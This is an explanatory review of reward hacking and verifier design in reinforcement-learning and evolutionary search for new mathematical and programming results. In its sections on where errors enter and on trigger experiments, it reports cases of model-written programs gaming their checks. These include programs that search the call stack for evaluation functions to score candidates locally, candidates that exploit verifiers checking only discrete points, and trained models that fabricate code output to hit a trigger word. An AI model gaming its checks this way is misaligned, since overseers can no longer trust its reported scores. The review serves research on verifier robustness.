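# Reward Hacking and Verifier Design in Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Search

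## How a verifier steers a search for new results

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the highly rewarded ones become more likely. A program or second model that checks attempts and computes the reward is called a verifier, or grader. In recent years, researchers have also used verifiers for open-ended search, in which a large language model writes thousands or millions of candidate solutions to an unsolved problem and the verifier picks out any that beat the best solution known. Because nobody has the final answer to compare with, any candidate the verifier scores as a new record counts as one until somebody looks more closely. Reward hacking, in which a candidate earns a high score without achieving the intended goal, is the best-known way for such a search to go wrong,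 but a plain mistake in the verifier can do the same damage.

The method suits problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used the cap set problem as their main example in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The goal is to find the largest set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to try. A proposed set is easy to check because any two vectors determine the third that would complete their line. For a set of 512 vectors, a program need only go through 130,816 pairs.

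### Evolutionary search with a frozen model

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, starts from a user-written scoring function and a first program, which can be trivial. In each round, it draws two programs from a database, favouring high scorers, and puts them into a prompt in order of score. The language model writes a new program based on them, and FunSearch runs it. If the program exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise, the program joins the database with its score and may be drawn for a later prompt. The language model's weights never change, so the search improves only through the programs in the database. After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension.

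In FunSearch, the model wrote only a small part of each program, a function that ranks vectors by priority. A fixed skeleton then added vectors in that order and skipped any that would complete a line, so an invalid cap set was unlikely to get through. AlphaEvolve, the successor system, can rewrite entire files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in six lines of pseudocode: sample a parent program and a few others as inspiration, build a prompt, get a proposed edit, apply it, run the verifier on the result, and store the child with its scores. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and surpassed it about 20% of the time.

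The verifier for such a problem can be very short. If the problem is to find the largest graph with some property, the verifier runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a construction within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored each program by the best construction it found. One call to the language model could then start a search through millions of constructions that took little compute.

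In all these systems, the score determines which candidates survive, which become parents and which one the researchers see at the end, so a scoring error can affect later candidates too. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) point out in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that one hacked program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, spread its trick through the population and make the rest of the search effectively meaningless. Rejecting a good candidate also affects the search, because that candidate has no descendants, but this error is harder to see.

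### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

A frozen model can use its earlier attempts only through the prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TTT-Discover, that also changes the model by running reinforcement learning on the one problem to be solved. It uses an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The model being trained is called the policy, and one attempt, from prompt to scored candidate, is a rollout. A run has 50 steps, and each step goes as follows.

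1. The system picks eight starting solutions from a buffer of earlier ones.
2. The policy makes 64 rollouts from each starting solution, 512 in all. Each consists of some reasoning and a piece of code.
3. The system extracts the code and, for mathematical problems, runs it to obtain a construction. The verifier then computes a reward, such as the inverse of a program's running time. A candidate that fails the validity checks gets zero.
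4. The scored candidates go into the buffer.
5. The training procedure updates the policy's weights once, on the entire batch of 512.

After 25,600 rollouts, at a cost of roughly $500, the system returns the single candidate with the highest reward.

The first step chooses a stored solution using a formula adapted from game-playing programs, which gives each solution s the priority Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)). Q(s) is the highest reward that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) grows with the rank of s in the buffer. n(s) is the number of times the search has expanded s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and the constant c sets how strongly the search favours solutions it has rarely expanded. Earlier methods used the mean reward of the descendants for Q, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the maximum because they care about the best outcome from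 a starting point, not the typical one.

Ordinary training aims for a high average reward because people will use the trained model repeatedly. In discovery, the best result is what matters, so a policy that fails almost every time is good enough if it sets one record. Suppose the fastest known version of some program takes 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 might need a breakthrough, yet a reward based on running time barely separates the two. TTT-Discover therefore maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β is an adjustable parameter. As β grows, this quantity comes to depend only on the best attempt.

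Suppose four rollouts have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Training for the average compares each reward with the mean, 1.5, and reinforces the two best rollouts. With β = 2, the new objective gives the four rollouts weights of about 0.01, 0.06, 0.47 and 3.46. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, it reinforces only rollouts with a weight above 1, so it discourages even the second-best. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training, so the actual weights differ, but a wrong score at the top of a batch affects the policy far more than it would in ordinary training.

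The gain from training the model during the search seems to vary by problem. In a competition to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, sampling 25,600 independent attempts from the untrained model gave a best time of 5,352 microseconds. Reusing earlier solutions without training cut this to 2,061, and the full method, which includes training, reached 1,203. The best human entry took 1,371. Each of the model's times comes from a single run. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared one search system with and without weight updates, using three random seeds. On an inequality where lower is better, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 1.521 with training and 1.549 without, although the untrained search had more steps. On a circle-packing problem, the two averages differed only in the fifth decimal place.

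### What counts as a discovery

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as finding a candidate s with R(s) > r_sota, where r_sota is the reward of the best-known solution ("sota" is short for "state of the art"). They add that a larger difference means a more significant discovery. Either the score R(s) or the reference value r_sota can be wrong while the other is right.

In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, the search looks for a step function whose score, the bound it certifies, is as small as possible. The function must have values between 0 and 1 and a prescribed integral. Without the condition on the integral, the function that is zero everywhere would get the best possible score, because it has no overlap. A verifier that didn't check the integral would therefore report large, false improvements on the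 best known bound, even if it had the correct value for that bound.

A wrong reference score, r_sota, can produce a false claim of discovery even when the verifier scores the candidate correctly. On an autocorrelation inequality where higher is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.9591. The best human result in the comparison was 0.9015, so the run would have counted as a discovery with that number as r_sota. But AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported no discovery. Their definition also sets r_sota equal to R(s_sota), which means that the same verifier should score the old record and the new candidate. A number copied from an earlier publication meets that condition only if it was checked by the same rules.

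### False positives and false negatives

The proxy score is the score the verifier reports, and the true score is the one a correct check of the intended goal would report. A false positive is an invalid or worse candidate that the verifier accepts or scores too highly, and a false negative is a valid or better candidate that it rejects or scores too low. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines the false positive rate of a yes-or-no verifier as the share of bad candidates it accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of good candidates it rejects. For a search with a continuous score, "accept" can be read as "score above the reference value".

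Suppose that a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are real improvements:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No improvement | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are real improvements. The verifier wrongly accepts 49 of the other 980, a false positive rate of 5%, and wrongly rejects 2 of the 20, a false negative rate of 10%. Of the 67 candidates it accepts, 49, or almost three quarters, are false. Real improvements are rare in open-ended search, so even a verifier with a low false positive rate can accept more false candidates than real ones.

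Verifiers differ in which errors they make more often. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model verifier that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. In a search, false positives are easier to notice than false negatives. A false record leaves an object that a sceptic can examine, whereas a rejected improvement usually leaves only a zero reward, like thousands of other attempts. TTT-Discover, for example, gives a program for a mathematical problem zero reward if it runs for more than ten minutes. The limit is reasonable, but a method that needed eleven minutes to break a record would receive the same reward as one that did not work.

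### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi identify four points at which errors enter the training loop. They mostly consider questions with known answers, but the same points exist in a search.

One is the reference, which is an answer key in ordinary training and a best-known record in discovery. Answer keys can be wrong. According to the survey, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, have errors.

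Between the model's output and the check, software extracts the answer and puts it into a standard form. A checker that compares strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference. Errors at this step can also favour the candidate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, mentions programs that got a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of object.

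A verifier may test less than the problem requires. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit verifiers that replaced a global condition with a discrete one. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the verifier checks only finitely many points, a function that is negative between those points can still pass.

Finally, a candidate program that runs in the same environment as the verifier may have enough access to alter or use it. Bäuerle and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, which is a sensible but incomplete precaution. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) documents a case from CloudCast, a task that requires a cloud scheduling algorithm. Some programs written by the model Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the call stack, the list of functions currently running, for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". They then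 tried to use those functions to score several solutions locally and keep the best, which did not require modifying the verifier.

The researchers found these programs by reading the output. Genuine solutions generally scored no higher than about 0.01 and hacked ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This filter is workable and reduces false positives, but it risks false negatives because it would also discard a genuine breakthrough that scored above the threshold.

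### Reward hacking and honest error

The CloudCast programs are a clear case of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. In the paper, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that when all stochastic policies are allowed, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward cannot guide a search.

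*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor when the true reward is below that of a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, the trained vehicles blocked the on-ramps so that the highway flowed freely, and the true reward fell below that of ordinary human driving. This definition, like the earlier one, concerns a policy's overall performance. A search keeps only one candidate, so it can return a hacked result even when nearly all its rollouts are sound. The natural baseline for a search is the best-known solution. A new record is hacked if its proxy score beats that solution's score but its true score does not.

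An accidental error in a verifier can make scores misleading even when nothing exploits it. Wang and colleagues found several typos in the evaluation function that AlphaEvolve's developers had published for one autocorrelation inequality. The typos turned it into a different optimisation problem, so any candidate would have been scored on that problem instead of the intended one. Wang and colleagues corrected the function and warned that their bounds were no longer directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

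An honest error in a verifier can lead to a hack. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Selection by score then steers the search towards the fault, even without any intention to cheat. One practical way to tell an honest error from a hack is to repair the verifier and check again. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers report whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole, and the same test helps with a suspicious record. Wang and colleagues applied a version of it to their circle packings. Their verifier allowed circles to overlap by up to one millionth, a tolerance inherited from earlier software. When they shrank every radius by that amount, the packings still beat AlphaEvolve's.

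## Why a rare grading error can win a large search

A verifier that wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000 would be good enough for most purposes, but in a search for a new record, real improvements may be even rarer.

### The chance that an accepted candidate is real

Let p be the share of candidates that are real improvements and f the false positive rate. Let τ be the true positive rate, the share of real improvements that the verifier accepts. A candidate is both real and accepted with probability τp, and both false and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted candidates that are real, or the verifier's precision, is then

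τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

A TTT-Discover run makes 25,600 rollouts. Suppose that one rollout in 100,000 is a real improvement, and that the verifier accepts every real improvement along with one in 10,000 of the other candidates. An average run would then produce about 0.26 real acceptances and 2.6 false ones, so only about 9% of accepted candidates would be real. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the rate of real improvements for an unsolved problem. If the record is already optimal, that rate is zero and every accepted candidate is false.

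Before the check, the odds that a candidate is real are about 1 to 100,000. Acceptance multiplies them by τ/f, which is 10,000 here, giving odds of 1 to 10. An accepted candidate is more likely real than false only if f is smaller than about τp. False negatives barely affect these odds. If the verifier rejected a tenth of all real improvements, its precision would fall from 9.1% to 8.3%.

A false positive rate this low is hard to measure in advance. A test of the verifier on 1,000 bad candidates would show no mistakes about 90% of the time, yet a run of 25,600 rollouts has a 92% chance of containing at least one false positive. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar theoretical result for verifiers with an adjustable threshold. The accuracy that repeated sampling can reach depends on how such a verifier behaves when the threshold is so strict that it accepts almost no bad candidates, and that behavior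 cannot be predicted from small-scale measurements.

All these figures treat attempts as independent, which fits a frozen model sampling from scratch better than a search that builds on its earlier solutions.

### The ceiling on repeated sampling

One might hope to make up for an imperfect verifier by sampling more. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the candidates its verifier accepts. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N attempts is

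(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. Suppose a model solves a programming task on 20% of attempts, and the tests accept all its correct programs and 10% of its wrong ones. After ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that the model has written a correct program but only a 69% chance that the system picks one. More attempts cannot raise the chance of picking a correct program above 71%. In the discovery example, 25,600 attempts give an 8.5% chance of a real result, and ten times as many give 9.1%.

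Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check which accepted programs were correct. Of the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited resampling, some of these models would remain less accurate than GPT-4o was in a single attempt.

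The risk of returning a wrong program also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the ones before. This happens because models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a wrong program is more likely to be the first to pass. Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to false positives. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. At lower penalties, the result varied more, and Code Llama models gained from many more attempts than Llama-3.1-70B did.

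Iyengar reports that wrong programs from GPT-4o passed HumanEval's original tests 31% of the time, against 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This finding and the previous one can both hold, because Iyengar's rate is a share of all wrong programs, while the rate that falls with ability is a share of accepted programs. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With Iyengar's rates, and tests that accept every correct program, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong and about 12% of the weak model's. The false positive rate depends on the model as well as the verifier, so a rate measured on one model's mistakes may be far too low for another's.

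Stroebl and colleagues consider false negatives less of a problem than false positives, since a system can keep sampling until a correct solution passes. That is reasonable for tasks a model solves fairly often, but with a single attempt, false negatives can easily do more harm. In Iyengar's data on agents that fix software bugs, filtering one attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt. A search with an expected 0.26 real improvements is in much the same position. If the verifier rejects the only real improvement, more sampling within the same budget will probably not produce another.

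### When a second check helps

Suppose accepted candidates must also pass a second check, which accepts one bad candidate in 1,000 and all the good ones. If the two checks are independent, only one bad candidate in 10 million passes both. The average run then has 0.0026 false acceptances instead of 2.6, and precision rises from 9% to 99%.

The multiplication fails if both checks share a flaw. If that flaw accounts for all the first check's false positives, the second check removes none of them and precision stays at 9%. Even if the flaw accounts for only a tenth of them, precision is only about 50%. Measuring the second check separately would probably not reveal the problem, because the candidates that pass both checks through the shared flaw are only one in 100,000 of the bad candidates and about 1% of the second check's false positives.

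This kind of overlap is common when language models act as verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. Iyengar found that at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500.

A majority vote can even make matters worse. A wrong answer that a judge accepts 60% of the time will win a majority of nine independent calls 73% of the time. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower the ceiling on a task exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, although the average hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of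 difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions. So extra judges can help, but someone has to measure their joint errors first.

Rerunning a fixed test suite adds no information, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied such false positives in MBPP, which has about three tests per task. The MBPP+ tests, about 105 per task, catch many of them because they try other inputs. Zhang also found that models with no reinforcement learning on these tasks already produced the same wrong outputs. A search that samples often enough and keeps whatever passes can therefore select a wrong program even if no model has learned to exploit the error.

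### Choosing the highest score

The calculations so far assume that the system picks an accepted candidate at random, but a discovery system returns the one with the highest score. Iyengar shows that under this rule, as the number of attempts grows, the chance of a correct result approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, which is the fraction of candidates with extreme scores that are real. The precision across all accepted candidates then no longer matters.

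In open-ended search, false positives are likely to rank at the top. Mathematics limits how good a real construction can be, and hardware limits how fast a real program can run, but the score gained from a verifier error may have no such limit. For example, the zero function in Erdős's minimum overlap problem and the typical hacked CloudCast program both outscore genuine solutions.

Suppose that every false positive scores higher than every real improvement, with the same rates as before. The search then returns a real improvement only if it finds at least one and has no false positives at all:

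| Attempts | Expected real acceptances | Expected false acceptances | Chance that a random accepted candidate is real | Chance that the highest scorer is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 25,600 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 256,000 | 2.6 | 26 | 9.1% | Almost zero |

In the last two columns, a run in which nothing passes counts as a failure. If the search returns a passing attempt at random, making it larger is wasteful beyond a certain point but does no harm. If it returns the one with the highest score, the chance of returning a real improvement peaks at about 3.5%, after roughly 9,500 attempts, and then falls. With 256,000 attempts, the search will probably find two or three real improvements but return an attempt that isn't one of them.

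That assumption is extreme. Under the opposite assumption, that real improvements always outscore false positives, choosing the highest score would return a real improvement whenever the search found one, and the search has a 23% chance of finding one in 25,600 attempts. Actual verifiers fall between these extremes. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

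### The weight of one inflated rollout

TTT-Discover also favours high scores when it updates the policy. Its objective, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call entropic, is the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), so training gives an attempt with reward R the weight

w = e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)],

where E stands for the average over attempts from the same starting solution.

Suppose in one group of 64 such attempts, 32 rollouts fail and get a reward of 0, 31 make honest progress and get 1, and one exploits a verifier error and gets 3. The table shows how strongly each method would encourage or discourage each rollout, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The figure is the reward minus the group's mean for the average reward, and w − 1 for the entropic objective.

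| Rollout | Reward | Average reward | Entropic, β = 2 | Entropic, adjusted β ≈ 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (32) | 0 | −0.53 | −0.90 | −0.69 |
| Honest progress (31) | 1 | +0.47 | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Inflated (1) | 3 | +2.47 | +37.9 | +16.4 |

At β = 2, the single inflated rollout receives 61% of the group's weight. It also receives all of the encouragement, because it raises the average of e^(βR) so much that training discourages the 31 honest rollouts. If the objective were the average reward, the inflated rollout would receive only 15% of the encouragement and the honest ones would share the rest.

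The last column uses TTT-Discover's method, which adjusts β for each group. It sets β so that the sum of q_n · ln(64 q_n) equals ln 2, where q_n is a rollout's share of the total weight. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when all shares are equal and grows as the weight concentrates on a few rollouts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the limit to keep a few outliers from dominating an update. In the example, the limit cuts the inflated rollout's share from 61% to 27%, and training encourages honest progress again. TTT-Discover's code compares each rollout with the average of the other 63, which raises the last figure in the column from 16.4 to 22.6.

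A more extreme error partly defeats this protection. If the inflated rollout had a reward of 300 instead of 3, β would drop to about 0.01, and the rollout's share would be only about 31%. But at such a low β, rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1 get almost the same weight, so training would discourage honest progress about as much as failure.

Concentrating on the best attempts helps when the scores are right. On the GPU kernel task, fixing β at 2 worsened the best time from 1,203 microseconds to 1,484, and training for the average reward worsened it to 1,986, again in single runs. But the objective and the buffer of earlier solutions both treat a verifier error the same as a breakthrough with the same score. The buffer admits only the two highest-scoring new candidates from each starting solution, so two false positives in a group are enough to keep out all the others, even before they have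 any lasting effect on the policy.

### Noisy scores

Random variation in the scores can also make a search overstate its result, even when every candidate is valid and the verifier has no exploitable flaw. Suppose that 25,600 kernels all run in exactly 1,000 microseconds, and that timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 microseconds. The fastest measurement will be around 960 microseconds, an apparent gain of 4%. New timings of the winning kernel would average 1,000 microseconds, so repeating the measurement exposes this kind of error. Repetition won't expose a wrong program that passes the same tests every time.

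If the candidates differ in true quality, the winner will usually be better than average, but by less than its measured lead. When true differences and measurement errors both follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate's expected true lead over the average is half its measured lead. Noise can also change which candidate wins. On a second GPU task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues selected kernels on three rented machines with the same type of AMD processor. A different kernel came out best on each machine, and none beat the top human entry by a statistically significant margin.

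*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a clear case of this problem in the design of agent scaffolds, which are programs that make a series of calls to a language model to answer a question. The paper compares three ways to search for a scaffold. Two are existing systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, which ask a language model to improve on earlier programs. The third samples 50 working scaffolds independently and keeps the best.

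The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions per exam in this data set. Each search ran each of its scaffolds three times on the 2024 questions, chose the one with the highest accuracy and tested it on the 2025 questions. All scaffolds called the same small model, GPT-4.1-nano, at most ten times per question. For comparison, the researchers hand-wrote a scaffold that sends the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

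All three searches chose scaffolds that did worse on the 2025 questions than this majority vote. The scaffolds' accuracy dropped by more than 10% between the two exams, while the majority vote's dropped by about 5%. The 2025 exam was probably harder, which would explain why every method's accuracy dropped, but not why the scaffolds' dropped more. Even on the same 2024 questions, when Gideoni and colleagues ran the chosen scaffolds ten times, their accuracy was lower than when they were selected. Independent sampling had also seemed to beat ShinkaEvolve on the 2025 questions, but that lead disappeared with ten runs.

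According to the paper, reducing the standard deviation of a typical accuracy to 0.5% would take more than 60 runs per question. With three runs, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2%, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 percentage points more accurate than it is. This is close to the extra drop that the searches showed. The majority vote had no such bias, because nobody had selected it for a high score on those questions. It also fitted within the limit of ten calls, so a search could in principle have found it.

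Running every scaffold 60 times would cost over 20 times as much as the usual three runs. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend a cascade, in which all scaffolds get a short first evaluation and only the best, for example the top 20%, get a longer one. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every scaffold the longer evaluation. They also ranked the finalists by the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of each rival, rather than by average accuracy. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions than any chosen with the noisier evaluation, and about as well as the majority vote over ten answers.

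## What grading errors teach the model during training

During training, each wrong reward makes similar responses more or less likely, so the policy's mistakes change over time, unlike those of a frozen model used in a search. Over thousands of updates, some verifier errors cancel out and only slow training, while others compound until the policy produces little besides the wrongly rewarded responses. Which of these happens depends less on the error rate than on whether the errors follow a pattern the policy can reproduce.

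### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose a verifier gives each response a reward r of 0 or 1, and let r* be the reward that a correct check would give. As before, f is the false positive rate, and g is the false negative rate, which equals 1 − τ. Suppose also that errors are random, so that every wrong response has the same chance f of passing and every correct response has the same chance g of failing. A wrong response then earns f on average, and a correct one earns 1 − g. One formula covers both cases:

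E[r | r*] = f + (1 − f − g) · r*.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The factor 1 − f − g, usually written J, is the difference between the average reward for a correct response and the average reward for a wrong one. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that grades by coin toss.

Most of the experiments in this section use GRPO or a close variant, which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a share a of the responses is correct, the average reward is f + Ja, where f is the verifier's false positive rate and J is its true positive rate minus f. On average, a correct response then scores J(1 − a) above the group's average, and a wrong one scores Ja below it. With a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 1 − a and a.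 Grading errors therefore shrink both gaps by the same factor, J, and f affects them only through J.

For example, if f is 0.2 and g is 0.1, then J is 0.7. In a group where a quarter of the responses are correct, a correct response beats the average by 0.525 instead of 0.75, and a wrong one falls short by 0.175 instead of 0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales these differences again.

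The sign of J therefore determines whether training improves the policy. If J is positive, the policy improves, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong responses receive more reward and the policy gets worse. Gupta and Joshi credit this prediction to a mathematical analysis by Rad and colleagues, whose experiments on code generation agreed with it. The experiments also showed that the type of error matters, even when J is the same. At J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 under correct rewards.

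Training can work despite a surprising amount of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. When they flipped the rewards on half the questions, which gives J = 0, the model learned nothing.

Other models were less tolerant. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. A small J weakens the average push towards correct responses but doesn't reduce the random scatter around it. Training then needs more attempts to average out the errors, and may run out of budget first.

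A verifier with a high J can still judge records poorly. The verifier in the previous section's main example had a J of 0.9999, yet about 91% of the candidates it accepted were false. Training can average out random false rewards because they fall on unrelated wrong responses and push the policy in different directions, but a search that returns a single candidate has no other results to average with it.

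If the error rates are known, training can correct for them by replacing r with (r − f)/J, which by the formula equals r* on average. Dividing by J magnifies noise when J is small. The group comparison would cancel the correction if the correction were applied first, so Cai and colleagues skip GRPO's usual rescaling when they use it. They also derive a second correction that needs only g. To estimate g, they send a sample of rejected responses to a small language model and count how many it accepts.

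### When the error depends on the response

The derivation assumes that f and g are the same for every question and response. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers often violate this, for instance when a stock phrase makes a language-model judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. Errors that depend on the question or the content of the response are called systematic.

Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and its verifier accepts all correct answers plus any response containing a certain word. If the word appears in 5% of both right and wrong responses, then f is 0.05 and J is 0.95, so the formula predicts almost normal learning. But every response with the word earns the full reward, while most responses without it earn nothing, so training can make the word more common. Once every response contains it, the same verifier has an f of 1 and a J of 0.

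So J depends on both the verifier and the policy, and training can change it. The false positive rate also no longer cancels out of the group comparison, because only the wrong responses that contain the word score above the group average.

### The trigger experiments

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built verifiers with errors of this kind and trained models against them. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Since a program can compute the exact answer, the researchers could track the true score throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each. At each step, the model generated four responses to each of 64 new questions. The researchers set the difficulty so that the models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct verifier.

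The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 fresh questions after training, in percent.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
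| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The Qwen model lost 3 points of accuracy when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but practically all its accuracy when the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "python". Random false positives and random false negatives had the same J, 0.5, but neither was consistently worse, because false positives hurt the Qwen model more and false negatives hurt OLMo more. The broad pattern held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, and again when they used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

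The two trigger words had different effects because the models adopted the behaviour that usually goes with each word. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model opened with that word and then did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. Once almost every response contained the word, all four responses to a question earned the same reward, so comparing them gave no further training signal and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the model wrote a short program and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced this habit, and the model lost the arithmetic ability it had at the start.

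To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern. They take all responses that contain the pattern and average how far each one's true reward lies above or below the average for its question, in standard deviations. A positive value means that responses with the pattern are right more often than other responses to the same questions. They then used about 60 common three-token phrases as triggers, training a separate OLMo model with each. Four of the phrases show the range of results:

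| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct arithmetic, and accuracy then levelled off. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared half as often. It did little damage, probably because correct arithmetic, which earns the same reward, became common before the phrase could.

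A verifier flaw has no effect if the policy never produces the output that triggers it. Egashira and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the "python" trigger. The model never wrote the word, and its accuracy rose as it would have with a correct verifier. Flaws are also less harmful when the pattern they reward is hard to produce deliberately. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the flaw mainly delayed learning.

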